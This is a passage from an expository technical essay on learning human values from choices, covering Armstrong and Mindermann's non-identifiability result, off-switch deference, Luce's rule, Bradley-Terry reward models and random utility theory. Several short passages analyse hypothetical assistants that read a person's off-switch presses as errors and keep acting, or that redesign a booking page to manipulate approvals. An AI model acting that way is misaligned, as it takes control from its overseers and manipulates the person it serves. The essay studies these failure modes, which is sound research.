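All four explanations predict the same answers from Alice. Random choices also have a trivial explanation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an analyst can always set the reward of an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If Alice approves a booking 60 percent of the time, approving gets a reward of −0.51 and refusing gets −0.92. These rewards fit her choices perfectly, but they mix what she enjoys now with what she expects to gain later.

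### Why simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Their argument has four steps.

1. Any compatible pair yields B through one short instruction, "apply p to R". No pair can therefore be much simpler than B itself.
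2. Short instructions also turn B into each of the three degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward of any pair takes little more than two minus signs. Even the most sensible explanation of Alice's behavior has an almost equally simple twin in which she wants the opposite.

They also conjecture that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and nobody has found a simple method for deciding.

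None of this proves the conjecture, because human behavior is complex too. If Alice's brain computes her choices from something like values and a planner, the shortest program for B might contain both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, since each has to include a program for B.

Any slight advantage one explanation has in simplicity would depend on the programming language. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program. Suppose the only candidates are a rational Alice and her reversed twin, and the language has a built-in command for finding a maximum, while finding a minimum takes two extra bits. The rational explanation then gets a probability of 80 percent and the reversed one 20 percent. In a language with the opposite design, the percentages swap. More data cannot change these percentages, because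 both explanations predict the same behavior.

In the first hotel example, asking a rational Alice is worth 18 and booking outright is worth 10. Under the reversed explanation, she approves exactly the bookings that are bad for her, so asking is worth −18 and booking outright is worth −10. With the first language, asking is worth 10.8 on average and booking outright is worth 6, so Δ is 4.8. With the second language, asking is worth −10.8 on average, so the assistant does better to shut down and Δ is −10.8.

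Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, and their theorem would be false in that language. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation and finding a maximum are short, though they admit that "reasonable" has no accepted definition. A designer who chose a language because it gave sensible answers would be building the missing knowledge about people into the language.

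Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Counting running time as well as program length leaves the indifferent planner almost as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but allows mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another in the rest.

### What a press of the off switch means

Suppose a robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to Alice, and she presses the off switch. If the robot believes she is right 90 percent of the time, the probability that the action is bad rises to 90 percent. If it believes she is wrong 90 percent of the time, the probability falls to 10 percent. If it considers the two beliefs equally likely, the probability stays at 50 percent. A hundred presses in similar cases would not show which belief is correct, since she might be reliably stopping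 bad actions or good ones.

A robot that interprets Alice's presses as errors will calculate a negative Δ and favor acting. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences "would take control away" from her. It could also have a reason to change her behavior. Suppose an assistant can redesign the booking page so that Alice approves everything. Her approvals would be compatible with two explanations. The assistant is 99 percent sure that the redesign would be manipulating her, but she might really value every booking she makes on the new page. If leaving her alone is worth 10, and the redesign is worth 9.9 on the first explanation and 30 on the second, the redesign is worth about 10.1 on average.

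*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a milder case, in which a system recommends a video each day. Each simulated user had tastes and weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliff-hangers. When a system knew both and chose the video the user was most likely to finish, users finished it about 77 percent of the time but ended up worse off by about 2.4 than if they had done something else. When a system chose the video closest to their tastes, users finished it only 46 percent of the time but ended up better off by about 3. The researchers could compare the two systems this way because they had set the users' tastes.

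### Weak assumptions and normative assumptions

Economists have found the same problem and are more optimistic about solving it. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, point out that even a fully rational person's choices do not show what is good for her without a further assumption. For example, she might choose cake whenever she had a choice, yet be happiest if someone else imposed a painful death on her. None of her choices could disprove this, but Kőszegi and Rabin are willing to rely on common sense to reject it.

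*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) shows how one weak assumption can let us infer both a person's mistakes and her preferences from her choices. A woman who has just seen a fair coin land heads six times can bet on either side. A correct bet on heads wins a dollar with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins it with probability 0.45. She bets on tails. If she wants the money and does not care how the coin lands, she must think tails has more than a 55 percent chance, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. After another six heads, she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. Because she thinks tails is more likely, we can infer that she prefers blueberries. If we assumed instead that she enjoys betting on a change, we could not infer from this choice which berries she prefers.

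This works well because a fair coin gives an objective standard for her beliefs. Other cases lack one. Someone who would be happier without candy in the house, but never gets rid of it, may wrongly expect to resist it or may hate admitting that she can't. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that simple choices cannot distinguish these explanations. Alice's refusals are often more like the candy case than the coin case.

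Armstrong and Mindermann agree that a few assumptions might be enough, and write that their result "is no reason for despair". They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions specify what counts as approximately rational and which values a person is likely to have. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* defines the term broadly, as anything that distinguishes between compatible pairs, so even the assumption that people are fully rational qualifies. The two sides agree that learning values from behavior requires added assumptions, and differ mainly over how easy these are to find.

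People seem to interpret each other without a normative assumption. Nearly everyone agrees that a man who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry. *Humans interpreting humans* attributes this agreement to the similar mental machinery people use to understand themselves and each other. It builds on this to propose the normative assumption that one person's judgment of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about them. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Armstrong adds that our usual explanations of people are simple only for a mind that already has this machinery. He concludes that an AI could predict people perfectly, decide that they are fully rational, and not be wrong. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which concerns only behavior. Evidence from inside the brain might favor one explanation, although someone would still have to decide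 which processes count as a person's values.

### Attempts to supply the missing assumption

Gorman and Armstrong compare normative assumptions to the labels in a training set and think a full list of them would be too complex to write by hand. They note that programmers may add some of these assumptions without realizing it when they correct "obvious" errors in data.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer rewards while assuming little about how agents plan. They trained a neural network to learn how simulated agents, some of them short-sighted or overconfident, planned their moves through small grids. When they first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent, acting on the rewards it inferred earned about 86 percent of the maximum on average, compared with about 3 percent without this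 initial training. Yet one network without the initial training correctly predicted 72 percent of a rational agent's moves on new grids, while its counterpart with the training predicted 64 percent. A model can therefore predict a person's behavior well and still be useless as a guide to what that person wants.

Another approach is to examine how a decision is made. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want money and have calculated that her hand is probably the best, or she may want her opponent to win and have judged from his confidence that he will. Both explanations fit the call, and their reward functions are exact opposites, but she would be using a different algorithm in each case. A short program could search an agent's code for a part that scores outcomes and a part that acts on the scores, but nobody can yet do this with a human brain.

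Researchers can also ask people which of their choices were mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had participants say which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow, then let them reconsider lottery choices that broke those rules. Many changed their choices to fit the rules. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that such judgments can shift with details as minor as the order of the questions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead uses tasks whose rewards are already known to supply the assumption needed to separate values from mistakes.

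### Noise models as normative assumptions

Each family of noise models restricts the planner, and so gives a press of the off switch a different meaning.

| Noise model | Assumption about the planner | Likely meaning of a press |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | Fewer mistakes when more is at stake | The action is bad, or she made a mistake that probably costs little |
| Random utility | No mistakes by her utilities at that moment | She did not want the action then |
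| Limited attention | No mistakes among the options she notices | The action is bad, or she overlooked the option to let it proceed |
| Menu dependence | Comparisons shift with the menu | The action looked bad beside the alternatives |

Luce's rule makes the probability of choosing each option proportional to exp(utility/β). If we reverse the sign of every utility and of β, the ratio stays the same, so the predictions do too. The reversed explanation of Alice's behavior is therefore a Luce model with a negative β. Analysts exclude it by requiring β to be positive, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what is good for them.

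Stronger assumptions let an AI learn more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning what is best for her. If an AI assumes only that her average regret shrinks toward zero, it can learn her preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how she values the others. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can estimate her whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she has been in each situation. That includes how much better one option is than another, which the AI needs to calculate Δ for an imperfect judge. But Boltzmann rationality assumes that she knows the value of every option exactly and errs only when she chooses, which few people could do.

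## Luce's rule and utility measured against noise

Inferring what people value from their behavior requires an assumption about how they make mistakes, which behavior alone cannot provide. Luce's rule is the most common such assumption. Economists call it the multinomial logit model, neuroscientists fit it to data as the softmax function, and AI developers train reward models with a version of it. Under this rule, how often a person chooses each option shows how she ranks the options and how much more she values one than another. But these differences are measured in units of her own noise, and the utilities have no zero point unless shutdown was among her options.

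### From one axiom to the exponential form

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the rule in his book *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). His axiom requires the ratio of two options' choice probabilities to be the same in every menu. If menus A and B both contain x and y, then

P(A, x) / P(A, y) = P(B, x) / P(B, y)

In the earlier example, Alice takes the central hotel on 75 percent of trips when the only alternative is the airport hotel, a ratio of 3 to 1, and on 60 percent when the page also lists a hostel. The axiom then requires her to take the airport hotel on 20 percent, which leaves 20 percent for the hostel. (The axiom is least plausible when the new option nearly duplicates an old one.)

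The exponential form follows in four steps if every option has some chance of being picked.

1. Pick any option r as a reference and set v(r) = 1. For every other option x, let v(x) be the ratio of x's probability to r's in a menu that contains both. By the axiom, every such menu gives the same number.
2. In a menu that contains x, y and r, the ratio of x's probability to y's is v(x)/v(y). By the axiom again, the ratio stays the same in menus without r.
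3. The probabilities in a menu add up to one, so P(A, x) = v(x) / Σ v(y), where the sum covers every option y in A.
4. Every v(x) is positive and so has a logarithm. If we define u(x) = β ln v(x) for some positive β, the rule becomes P(A, x) = exp(u(x)/β) / Σ exp(u(y)/β).

With the airport hotel as the reference, v is 1 for the airport hotel, 3 for the central hotel and 1 for the hostel.

Only the first three steps depend on the axiom. The fourth is a choice of scale, and v itself could serve as the utility function. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) call v "utility" in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*. The central hotel is worth three times as much as the airport hotel on that scale, and 1.10β more on the logarithmic scale. Using the exponential form to measure what a person values also means assuming that equal differences in value always produce equal odds. One justification is that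 the same probabilities arise if she maximizes utility plus Gumbel-distributed random shocks, but that is also an assumption about noise.

### Gaps in units of noise

Taking logarithms of the ratio gives

ln[P(A, x) / P(A, y)] = (u(x) − u(y)) / β

The data therefore identify u/β up to an added constant, but not u and β separately. Suppose Alice books hotels in a hurry on her phone, with β = 20, and flights carefully at her desk, with β = 5. If she splits her choices 75 to 25 in both cases, the utility gap is 22 between the two hotels and 5.5 between the two flights. An assistant that assumed the same β for both decisions would conclude that she cares equally about them. Gaussian noise causes the same problem, because in Benavoli and colleagues' model her choices depend only on the gap divided by the size of the noise.

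Without noise, though, Alice's choices would give only a ranking. How often she makes mistakes shows how close the options are, but mistakes are rare when the gap is large. If she picks the worse option once in 100 choices, the gap is 4.6β, and if she picks it once in 1,000, the gap is 6.9β. An assistant that had watched her make 100 choices without a mistake could hardly tell which of these gaps was right.

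Estimating these frequencies takes many repetitions of the same choice, and most experiments include few. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, describes an experiment in which Schmidt and Neugebauer gave 24 people the same 28 choices between lotteries on three consecutive days. The participants often changed their answers, even though they had the option of saying they were indifferent. But each person's three answers to a question can only give a frequency of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent.

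The assistant can decide whether to defer without knowing β if Alice is as noisy when she answers a proposal as she was in the choices the assistant learned from. It can then calculate Δ in units of noise, since the unit does not affect the sign. Any utility lost by asking must be measured in the same units. But if the assistant misjudges how noisy her answers are, it can get the sign of Δ wrong.

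### Why shutdown must be on the menu

Not knowing the added constant is more serious, because without it we can't tell whether either hotel is better than no booking. The table shows two ways Alice might choose when "no booking" is also available, with the value of no booking set to zero.

| Option | Share, case 1 | Value, case 1 | Share, case 2 | Value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central hotel | 72% | 2.89β | 30% | −0.69β |
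| Airport hotel | 24% | 1.79β | 10% | −1.79β |
| No booking | 4% | 0 | 60% | 0 |

The value of the central hotel in case 1, for example, is β ln(72/4). In both cases Alice takes the central hotel three times as often as the airport hotel, and the gap between the two hotels' values is 1.10β. But if an assistant proposed the airport hotel, she would agree 86 percent of the time in case 1 and 14 percent in case 2.

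Alice does not need to have compared every option with shutdown directly. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that Luce's rule puts two options on the same scale if a chain of overlapping menus links them. Suppose Alice picks the central hotel over the airport hotel by 3 to 1, picks the airport hotel and the hostel equally often, and picks the hostel over no booking by 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios gives 12 to 1 for the central hotel over no booking, so the central hotel is worth 2.48β and she should approve it 92 percent of the time. If no chain links two groups of options, the utilities in one group can all shift by the same amount without affecting the fit.

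Each link in the chain requires a menu from which Alice sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other. If she always books something, adding a "no booking" button to the page does not create a link, because her choices show that booking is better but not by how much.

Her answers to an assistant's past proposals are especially useful because each is a choice between one action and shutdown. Experimenters call this a star design, with shutdown at the center. If Luce's rule holds, her approval rates give each action's value relative to shutdown, in units of noise. But the rates can't be used to test the rule, because whatever they are, some set of utilities fits them exactly.

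Testing the rule requires menus that form a loop. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that choices follow the rule if and only if, around every loop, the product of the choice probabilities is the same in both directions. With three options x, y and z offered in pairs, the probability of picking x over y, times that of y over z, times that of z over x, must equal the product of the three reverse probabilities. Loops can also include larger menus. For example, no set of utilities can make Alice's choices fit Luce's rule if she approves the central hotel more often than the airport hotel when the assistant proposes each on its own, but picks the airport hotel more often than the central one from a page listing both of them and a hostel.

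### Other noise, other gaps

Suppose an assistant has proposed three kinds of action many times, and Alice approved them 60, 90 and 99 percent of the time. The table gives the three actions' values under four assumptions about the noise in her comparisons. Each row sets the first action's value to 1, and the last column gives the probability that she would pick the third action over the second if she had to choose.

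| Noise | Approved 60% | Approved 90% | Approved 99% | Third over second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 59% |
| Gaussian | 1 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 85% |
| Logit | 1 | 5.4 | 11.3 | 92% |
| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 1 | 9.5 | 98 | 99% |

All four rows fit the approval rates perfectly. The ranking is the same in each, and every action is better than shutdown, but the rows differ in how much better the third action is.

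Even the choice between the two most popular models can change what an assistant should do. Suppose it can either produce the second outcome for certain or take an even chance of the third outcome or nothing. Under Gaussian noise, the certain outcome is worth 5.1 and the gamble 4.6, so the assistant should take the certain outcome. Under logit noise, they are worth 5.4 and 5.7, so it should gamble.

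Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recalls a 1950 warning by Koopmans and Reiersøl that economists should resist specifying a model just because it makes the quantity they want identifiable. She reviews an alternative approach, which starts with assumptions that are easy to defend and reports every value that fits them. For the third action in the table, this gives a range of 4.9 to 98 if we consider only these four kinds of noise. If we allow any approval curve that rises with value and passes through 50 percent at zero, we can determine only the ranking and the position of shutdown.

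### Debreu's conditions for recovering the gaps

The four noise models predict different choices between the second and third actions (last column of the table), so offering Alice that choice would rule some of them out. With enough options, an analyst could learn the utilities without assuming a particular noise curve. If Alice picks x over y exactly as often as she picks y over z, then y's utility is halfway between those of x and z under any curve that rises with the utility gap. The analyst can then find options halfway between those, and repeat until the scale is as fine as they like.

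*Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), by the economist Gérard Debreu, states conditions under which this works. Let p(a, b) be the probability that a person picks a over b when she has to pick one. Ryan sets out the two conditions as follows.

- **The quadruple condition.** For any four options, p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d) if and only if p(a, c) ≥ p(b, d). If choice probabilities depend only on utility differences, both inequalities mean that u(a) + u(d) ≥ u(b) + u(c).
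- **Solvability.** If p(a, b) ≥ q ≥ p(a, c) for some q strictly between 0 and 1, there is an option e for which p(a, e) = q.

Under these conditions, there is a utility function u such that p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d) if and only if u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so it is cardinal.

Solvability requires a rich set of options. Three hotels can't satisfy it unless Alice is indifferent among them, but hotels at every possible price might. Ryan's example of a rich set is all lotteries over some fixed prizes. Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition is not enough without richness.

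The quadruple condition can also fail. Ryan constructs a hypothetical person whose chance of picking the better option rises with the utility gap until it reaches 75 percent and then stays there. She picks a over b more than half the time, but picks each of them over a much worse option c exactly 75 percent of the time. Once a gap is large enough to bring her to 75 percent, her choices no longer reveal its size.

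Experiments give another reason for doubt. Ryan acknowledges that people rarely pick an option that is clearly worse, even when little is at stake, and that models based on utility differences fail to account for this. Suppose a page lists the same room at $99 and $100, and Alice picks the cheaper listing 98 percent of the time. Under Luce's rule, a dollar would be worth 3.9β to her, more than three times the gap between the central and airport hotels. Even if her choices satisfied Debreu's conditions, the theorem would show only that some scale of differences fits them. Treating those differences as what matters to her would still require a normative assumption.

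### Reward models as Luce's rule for pairs

To train a reward model on raters' choices between pairs of answers, developers usually pick the scores r that make those choices as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

p(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

This is Luce's rule for a choice between two options, with β set to 1. The reward gap is therefore the log of the ratio of the two choice probabilities, and its size depends on how carefully the raters worked. If raters prefer one answer 75 percent of the time, the gap is 1.10. If halving the noise in their judgments raises that figure to 90 percent, the gap doubles to 2.20, even though the answers are the same.

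*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways human judgments violate the model. People's preferences can be circular, because different qualities matter in different comparisons. If raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 70 to 30, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50 percent preference in every comparison. Raters can also have different preferences, which is harder to detect because developers usually pool the raters' judgments.

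### What one reward model learns from mixed raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income, her reading of the instructions or the day of the week. Its example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students.

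Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20 percent gain 20. Including the information is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 on average. If every user votes for what is better for her, 80 percent vote against including it, and the reward model scores it ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to leaving it out. Developers who interpreted this score as the preference of one typical noisy user would conclude that the low-income students who voted for it had made a mistake.

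Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. With more than two answers, an answer's rank can therefore depend on which other answers the raters saw.

For example, suppose 60 percent of raters value answers A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the other 40 percent value them at 0, 2 and 1.

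| Answer | Average value | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 1.4 | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 0.4 | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

A has the highest average value and wins a majority against each of the others, but the reward model gives B the highest reward. If developers removed C, which every rater considers worse than B, the model would rank A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen even when the majority favors the answer with the higher average value in every pair.

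Rewards learned from mixed data still rank answers by their average value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, and the noise is not too unusual. The ranking can be wrong when raters disagree much more about some answers than others, as with the Pell Grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, any deterministic procedure that uses only the pairs and the winners will misrank average values for some population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a related result that pairs cannot identify the hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

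The effect also appears in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25 percent for the model trained on both.

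They also trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores. Using the average of the range did not help, as these models still preferred the harmful answer 31 to 32 percent of the time. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced this to 20 percent for one version and 13 percent for the other, but made both about two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness than the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from caution about answers on which the two standards disagreed.

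### How far the fit can go wrong

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measures departures from the Bradley-Terry model by the largest difference between a true choice probability and the model's best fit. The difference is about 8 percentage points in an example where raters agree moderately well. An error of that size distorts the inferred reward gap most when the true probability is near 0 or 1. For example, the gap is off by 0.3 if the true probability is 50 percent and the fit gives 58, but by 1.7 if the true probability is 90 percent and the fit gives 98.

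*The Deterministic Horizon* also argues that any departure raises the number of comparisons needed for n answers from the order of n log n to n². For 1,000 answers, ignoring constants, that means a million comparisons instead of about 7,000. But the n² bound grows as the departure gets smaller, so it seems to describe the comparisons needed to measure the departure more than those needed for a usable ranking.

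*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example of an error that more data would not correct. The example has two answers of one kind and two of another. If we weight the pairs by how often the untrained chatbot produces each answer, the raters' log odds favor the first kind by about 0.32 on average. Yet the best Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited comparisons gives the first kind a reward about 0.07 lower than the second on average. A developer who used these rewards to infer which kind of answer raters favored would choose the wrong one.

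Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility is at risk. In their model every rater follows Luce's rule exactly, with her own utilities between 0 and 1 and the same β as everyone else. (They use the letter β for the inverse.) The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. If each rater makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

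(1/(2β)) × (1 + exp(−1/β)) / (1 − exp(−1/β))

This is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 0.2 and 5 when β is 0.1. The worst case is therefore worse with careful raters, because the votes of people who rarely err show which answer they prefer but almost nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

The proof describes a population whose vote totals don't reveal the best answer. With β = 0.1, 4.8 percent of raters value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 95.2 percent value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority almost always votes for the special answer, and the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time, so every pair of answers splits the vote evenly. The special answer is worth 0.048 on average and the others 0.0095, a fivefold difference, but a Bradley-Terry fit gives them all the same reward. If each rater made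 several comparisons, a method that tracked which rater made each comparison might find the special answer.

Picking the answer with the highest Bradley-Terry reward can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion is at most the square of the limit, or 25 when β is 0.1, and at least about twice the limit when β is very small. The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, so its top-ranked chatbot could be much less useful on average than another on the list.

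An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids fitting a reward. It looks for a chatbot whose answers win at least half the time on average against those of any permitted rival, and it achieves the lowest possible distortion.

Ordinary training gives worse results when developers limit how far the chatbot can move from its starting point, as they usually do. In an example with β = 0.1 again, all but one in 5,000 raters value answers a, b and c at 0.1, 0 and 1, while the rest value b at 1 and the others at 0. Answer a is then worth 500 times as much as b on average. But if c appears in the comparisons about 22,000 times as often as either of the others, b gets a higher reward than a because it wins slightly more often against c. A chatbot that almost never produces c, and can't move far enough to start, will learn to give answer b.

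Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially as β shrinks, and that it has no limit if developers can choose which answers to pair. The exponential result holds only when the answers raters compare differ greatly from those the chatbot initially gives. It is an open question whether ordinary training can do as badly when the two match.

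## Random utility and noise as changing taste

Luce's rule describes how often a person picks each option but not why her choices vary. In random utility models, they vary because her tastes change, and each time she picks whatever she likes best at that moment. An AI that is deciding whether to defer needs to know if this is true. If Alice refuses a hotel because she doesn't feel like traveling, she avoids a bad booking, but if she refuses because she misread the price, she misses a good one.

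### A probability for every ranking

The general model assigns a probability to every ranking of the options. Each time Alice chooses, she draws a ranking and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. P(A, x) is therefore the total probability of the rankings that put x above everything else in A. The ranking probabilities are the same for every menu, which makes the model testable.

In the earlier example, adding a hostel to a page with the central and airport hotels lowers the central hotel's share from 75 to 60 percent. The model implies that on 15 percent of trips she ranks the hostel first, the central hotel second and the airport hotel last. If adding the hostel had instead raised the central hotel's share to 80 percent, she would need that ranking on −5 percent of trips, so no set of probabilities would fit.

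Around 1960, the economists H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak extended this subtraction to any number of options. Their Block-Marschak polynomial for an option x in a menu A is

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^|B∖A| P(B, x)

where the sum covers every menu B that contains all of A, and |B∖A| is the number of extra options in B. If the model is correct, q(x, A) is the probability that she ranks x above the rest of A and below everything outside A. A probability cannot be negative, so neither can q. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978: if no polynomial is negative, some distribution over rankings fits the data.

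The test can fail even when no option gains from having more competition. Suppose the central hotel's share against the airport hotel is 60 percent. It falls to 40 percent if the page adds either a hostel or a guesthouse, and to 10 percent if it adds both. The polynomial is 60 − 40 − 40 + 10 = −10 percent. The hostel and the guesthouse each take 20 points from the central hotel when added alone, so under random utility they can take at most 40 together, but here they take 50.

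Falmagne's test requires data from every menu. Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, gives a one-paragraph proof of an alternative that works with any collection of menus. Take any list of possible choices, with repeats allowed, and add up their probabilities. The total must not exceed the highest total that a person with one fixed ranking could reach. For choices between pairs drawn from at most five options, the test reduces to a set of triangle inequalities:

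p(x, z) ≤ p(x, y) + p(y, z)

This holds because anyone who ranks x above z must rank x above y, or y above z, or both. The raters with circular preferences in the earlier example violate it. They pick C over A 70 percent of the time, but C over B and B over A only 30 percent of the time each, for a total of 60. Changing tastes can produce circular majorities among three options, but the three majorities can't all exceed two thirds.

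### Different tastes, identical choices

Data that pass these tests may fit more than one distribution. Peter Fishburn gave the standard example in 1998, with four options and two rankings that are equally likely. Writing each ranking from best to worst, the person could alternate between abcd and badc, or between abdc and bacd. The two pairs have no ranking in common, yet they produce the same choices from every menu:

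| Menu | Choices under either pair of rankings |
|---|---|
| Contains both a and b | a half the time, b half the time |
| Contains only one of a and b | Always that one |
| Only c and d | c half the time, d half the time |

The data show how often Alice prefers a to b and how often she prefers c to d, but not how often she does both at the same time. Suppose a and b are hotels, c is no booking and d is a hostel. Alice asks for hotel a today, and both hotels turn out to be full. If her rankings are abcd and badc, she would rather have no booking than the hostel. If they are abdc and bacd, she would rather have the hostel. An assistant that knew which pair was right could act without asking, but it could not learn this from the frequencies of her choices, however many choices it observed.

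*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) shows exactly when the problem arises. It occurs with two rankings that have the same options in their top places, but in a different order, and that also order the remaining options differently. Swapping the lower parts of these rankings produces two new rankings that explain the choices equally well. The distribution is unique if and only if there is no such pair in which both rankings have positive probability.

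With three options or fewer, no pair can meet this description, so the distribution is always unique. With four or more, Turansick proves that data following Luce's rule never determine the distribution. For example, suppose a person is equally likely to choose any option from every menu drawn from a, b, c and d. She might draw all 24 rankings equally often. Or she might never draw abcd or badc, and draw abdc and bacd each twice as often as each of the other 20. Luce's rule gives the four options equal utility in both cases. Turansick also shows that learning only which rankings a person ever draws is no easier, because any data that identify those rankings also identify their probabilities.

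An analyst can restore uniqueness by restricting how tastes vary. In *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu assume that the options have a natural order, such as from cheapest to most expensive. They also assume that the person's possible rankings can be arranged in a sequence along which her preference between any two options switches at most once, and always toward the one that comes earlier in the natural order. This fits someone whose tastes vary in only one respect, such as how much she minds spending money.

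In Fishburn's example, the assumption selects abcd and badc if the natural order is a, b, c, d. If the order is a, b, d, c, it selects abdc and bacd. Her choices are the same in both cases, so the conclusion about her tastes depends on which order the analyst considers natural.

### Lotteries and the limits of uniqueness

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer found a different restriction in 2006. In their model the options are lotteries, and every utility function the person might draw obeys expected utility theory, so she values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. Her choices then determine a unique distribution of tastes.

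The case of three prizes shows why. Suppose Alice always likes the central hotel best and no booking least, with their utilities fixed at 1 and 0. The airport hotel's utility, m, lies between them and varies from day to day. She can choose either the airport hotel for certain or a lottery that gives her the central hotel with probability t and no booking otherwise. She picks the lottery whenever m is below t, so repeating the offer at different values of t reveals the whole distribution of m.

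*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) extends this reasoning to any number of prizes. From how often a person picks one lottery over slight variations of it, we can work out the distribution of every weighted sum of her utilities. By a standard theorem of probability, these distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities.

People often violate expected utility theory. In the Allais paradox, for example, many people favor certainty more strongly than any expected utility function allows. Lin therefore asks whether uniqueness still holds under more flexible theories.

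| Type of preference | How it departs from expected utility | Unique distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointment aversion | Outcomes above and below a lottery's overall value get different weights | Yes |
| Weighted expected utility | Each prize has a weight that adjusts its probability | With three prizes, but not with four or more |
| Betweenness | Requires only that a random mixture of two lotteries rank between them | No |

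The counterexample for betweenness adapts Fishburn's swap. Two people agree on which lotteries are as good as the middle prize, but differ in how they compare lotteries above and below that level. Exchanging their preferences below it creates two new people whose combined choices are the same as the original pair's. Uniqueness also fails for weighted expected utility, which is more surprising because that model has a fixed number of parameters and stays close to expected utility. Lin concludes that a small number of parameters does not guarantee uniqueness, and leaves open what does.

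A good fit doesn't show that the restriction is true, either. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) constructs a population in which nobody follows expected utility theory but whose combined choices fit it perfectly. Recording the choices that the same draw of tastes produces from several menus can help, because the swaps change how often those choices occur together.

*Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) used such records for 2,135 people, who each made a series of choices between pairs of lotteries. About 8 percent made choices that no fixed utility function could explain. A model that let each person's utilities change freely over time passed the statistical test, but the version that required expected utility failed. Gul and Pesendorfer's guarantee may therefore not apply to people like these.

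### The monotonicity dispute

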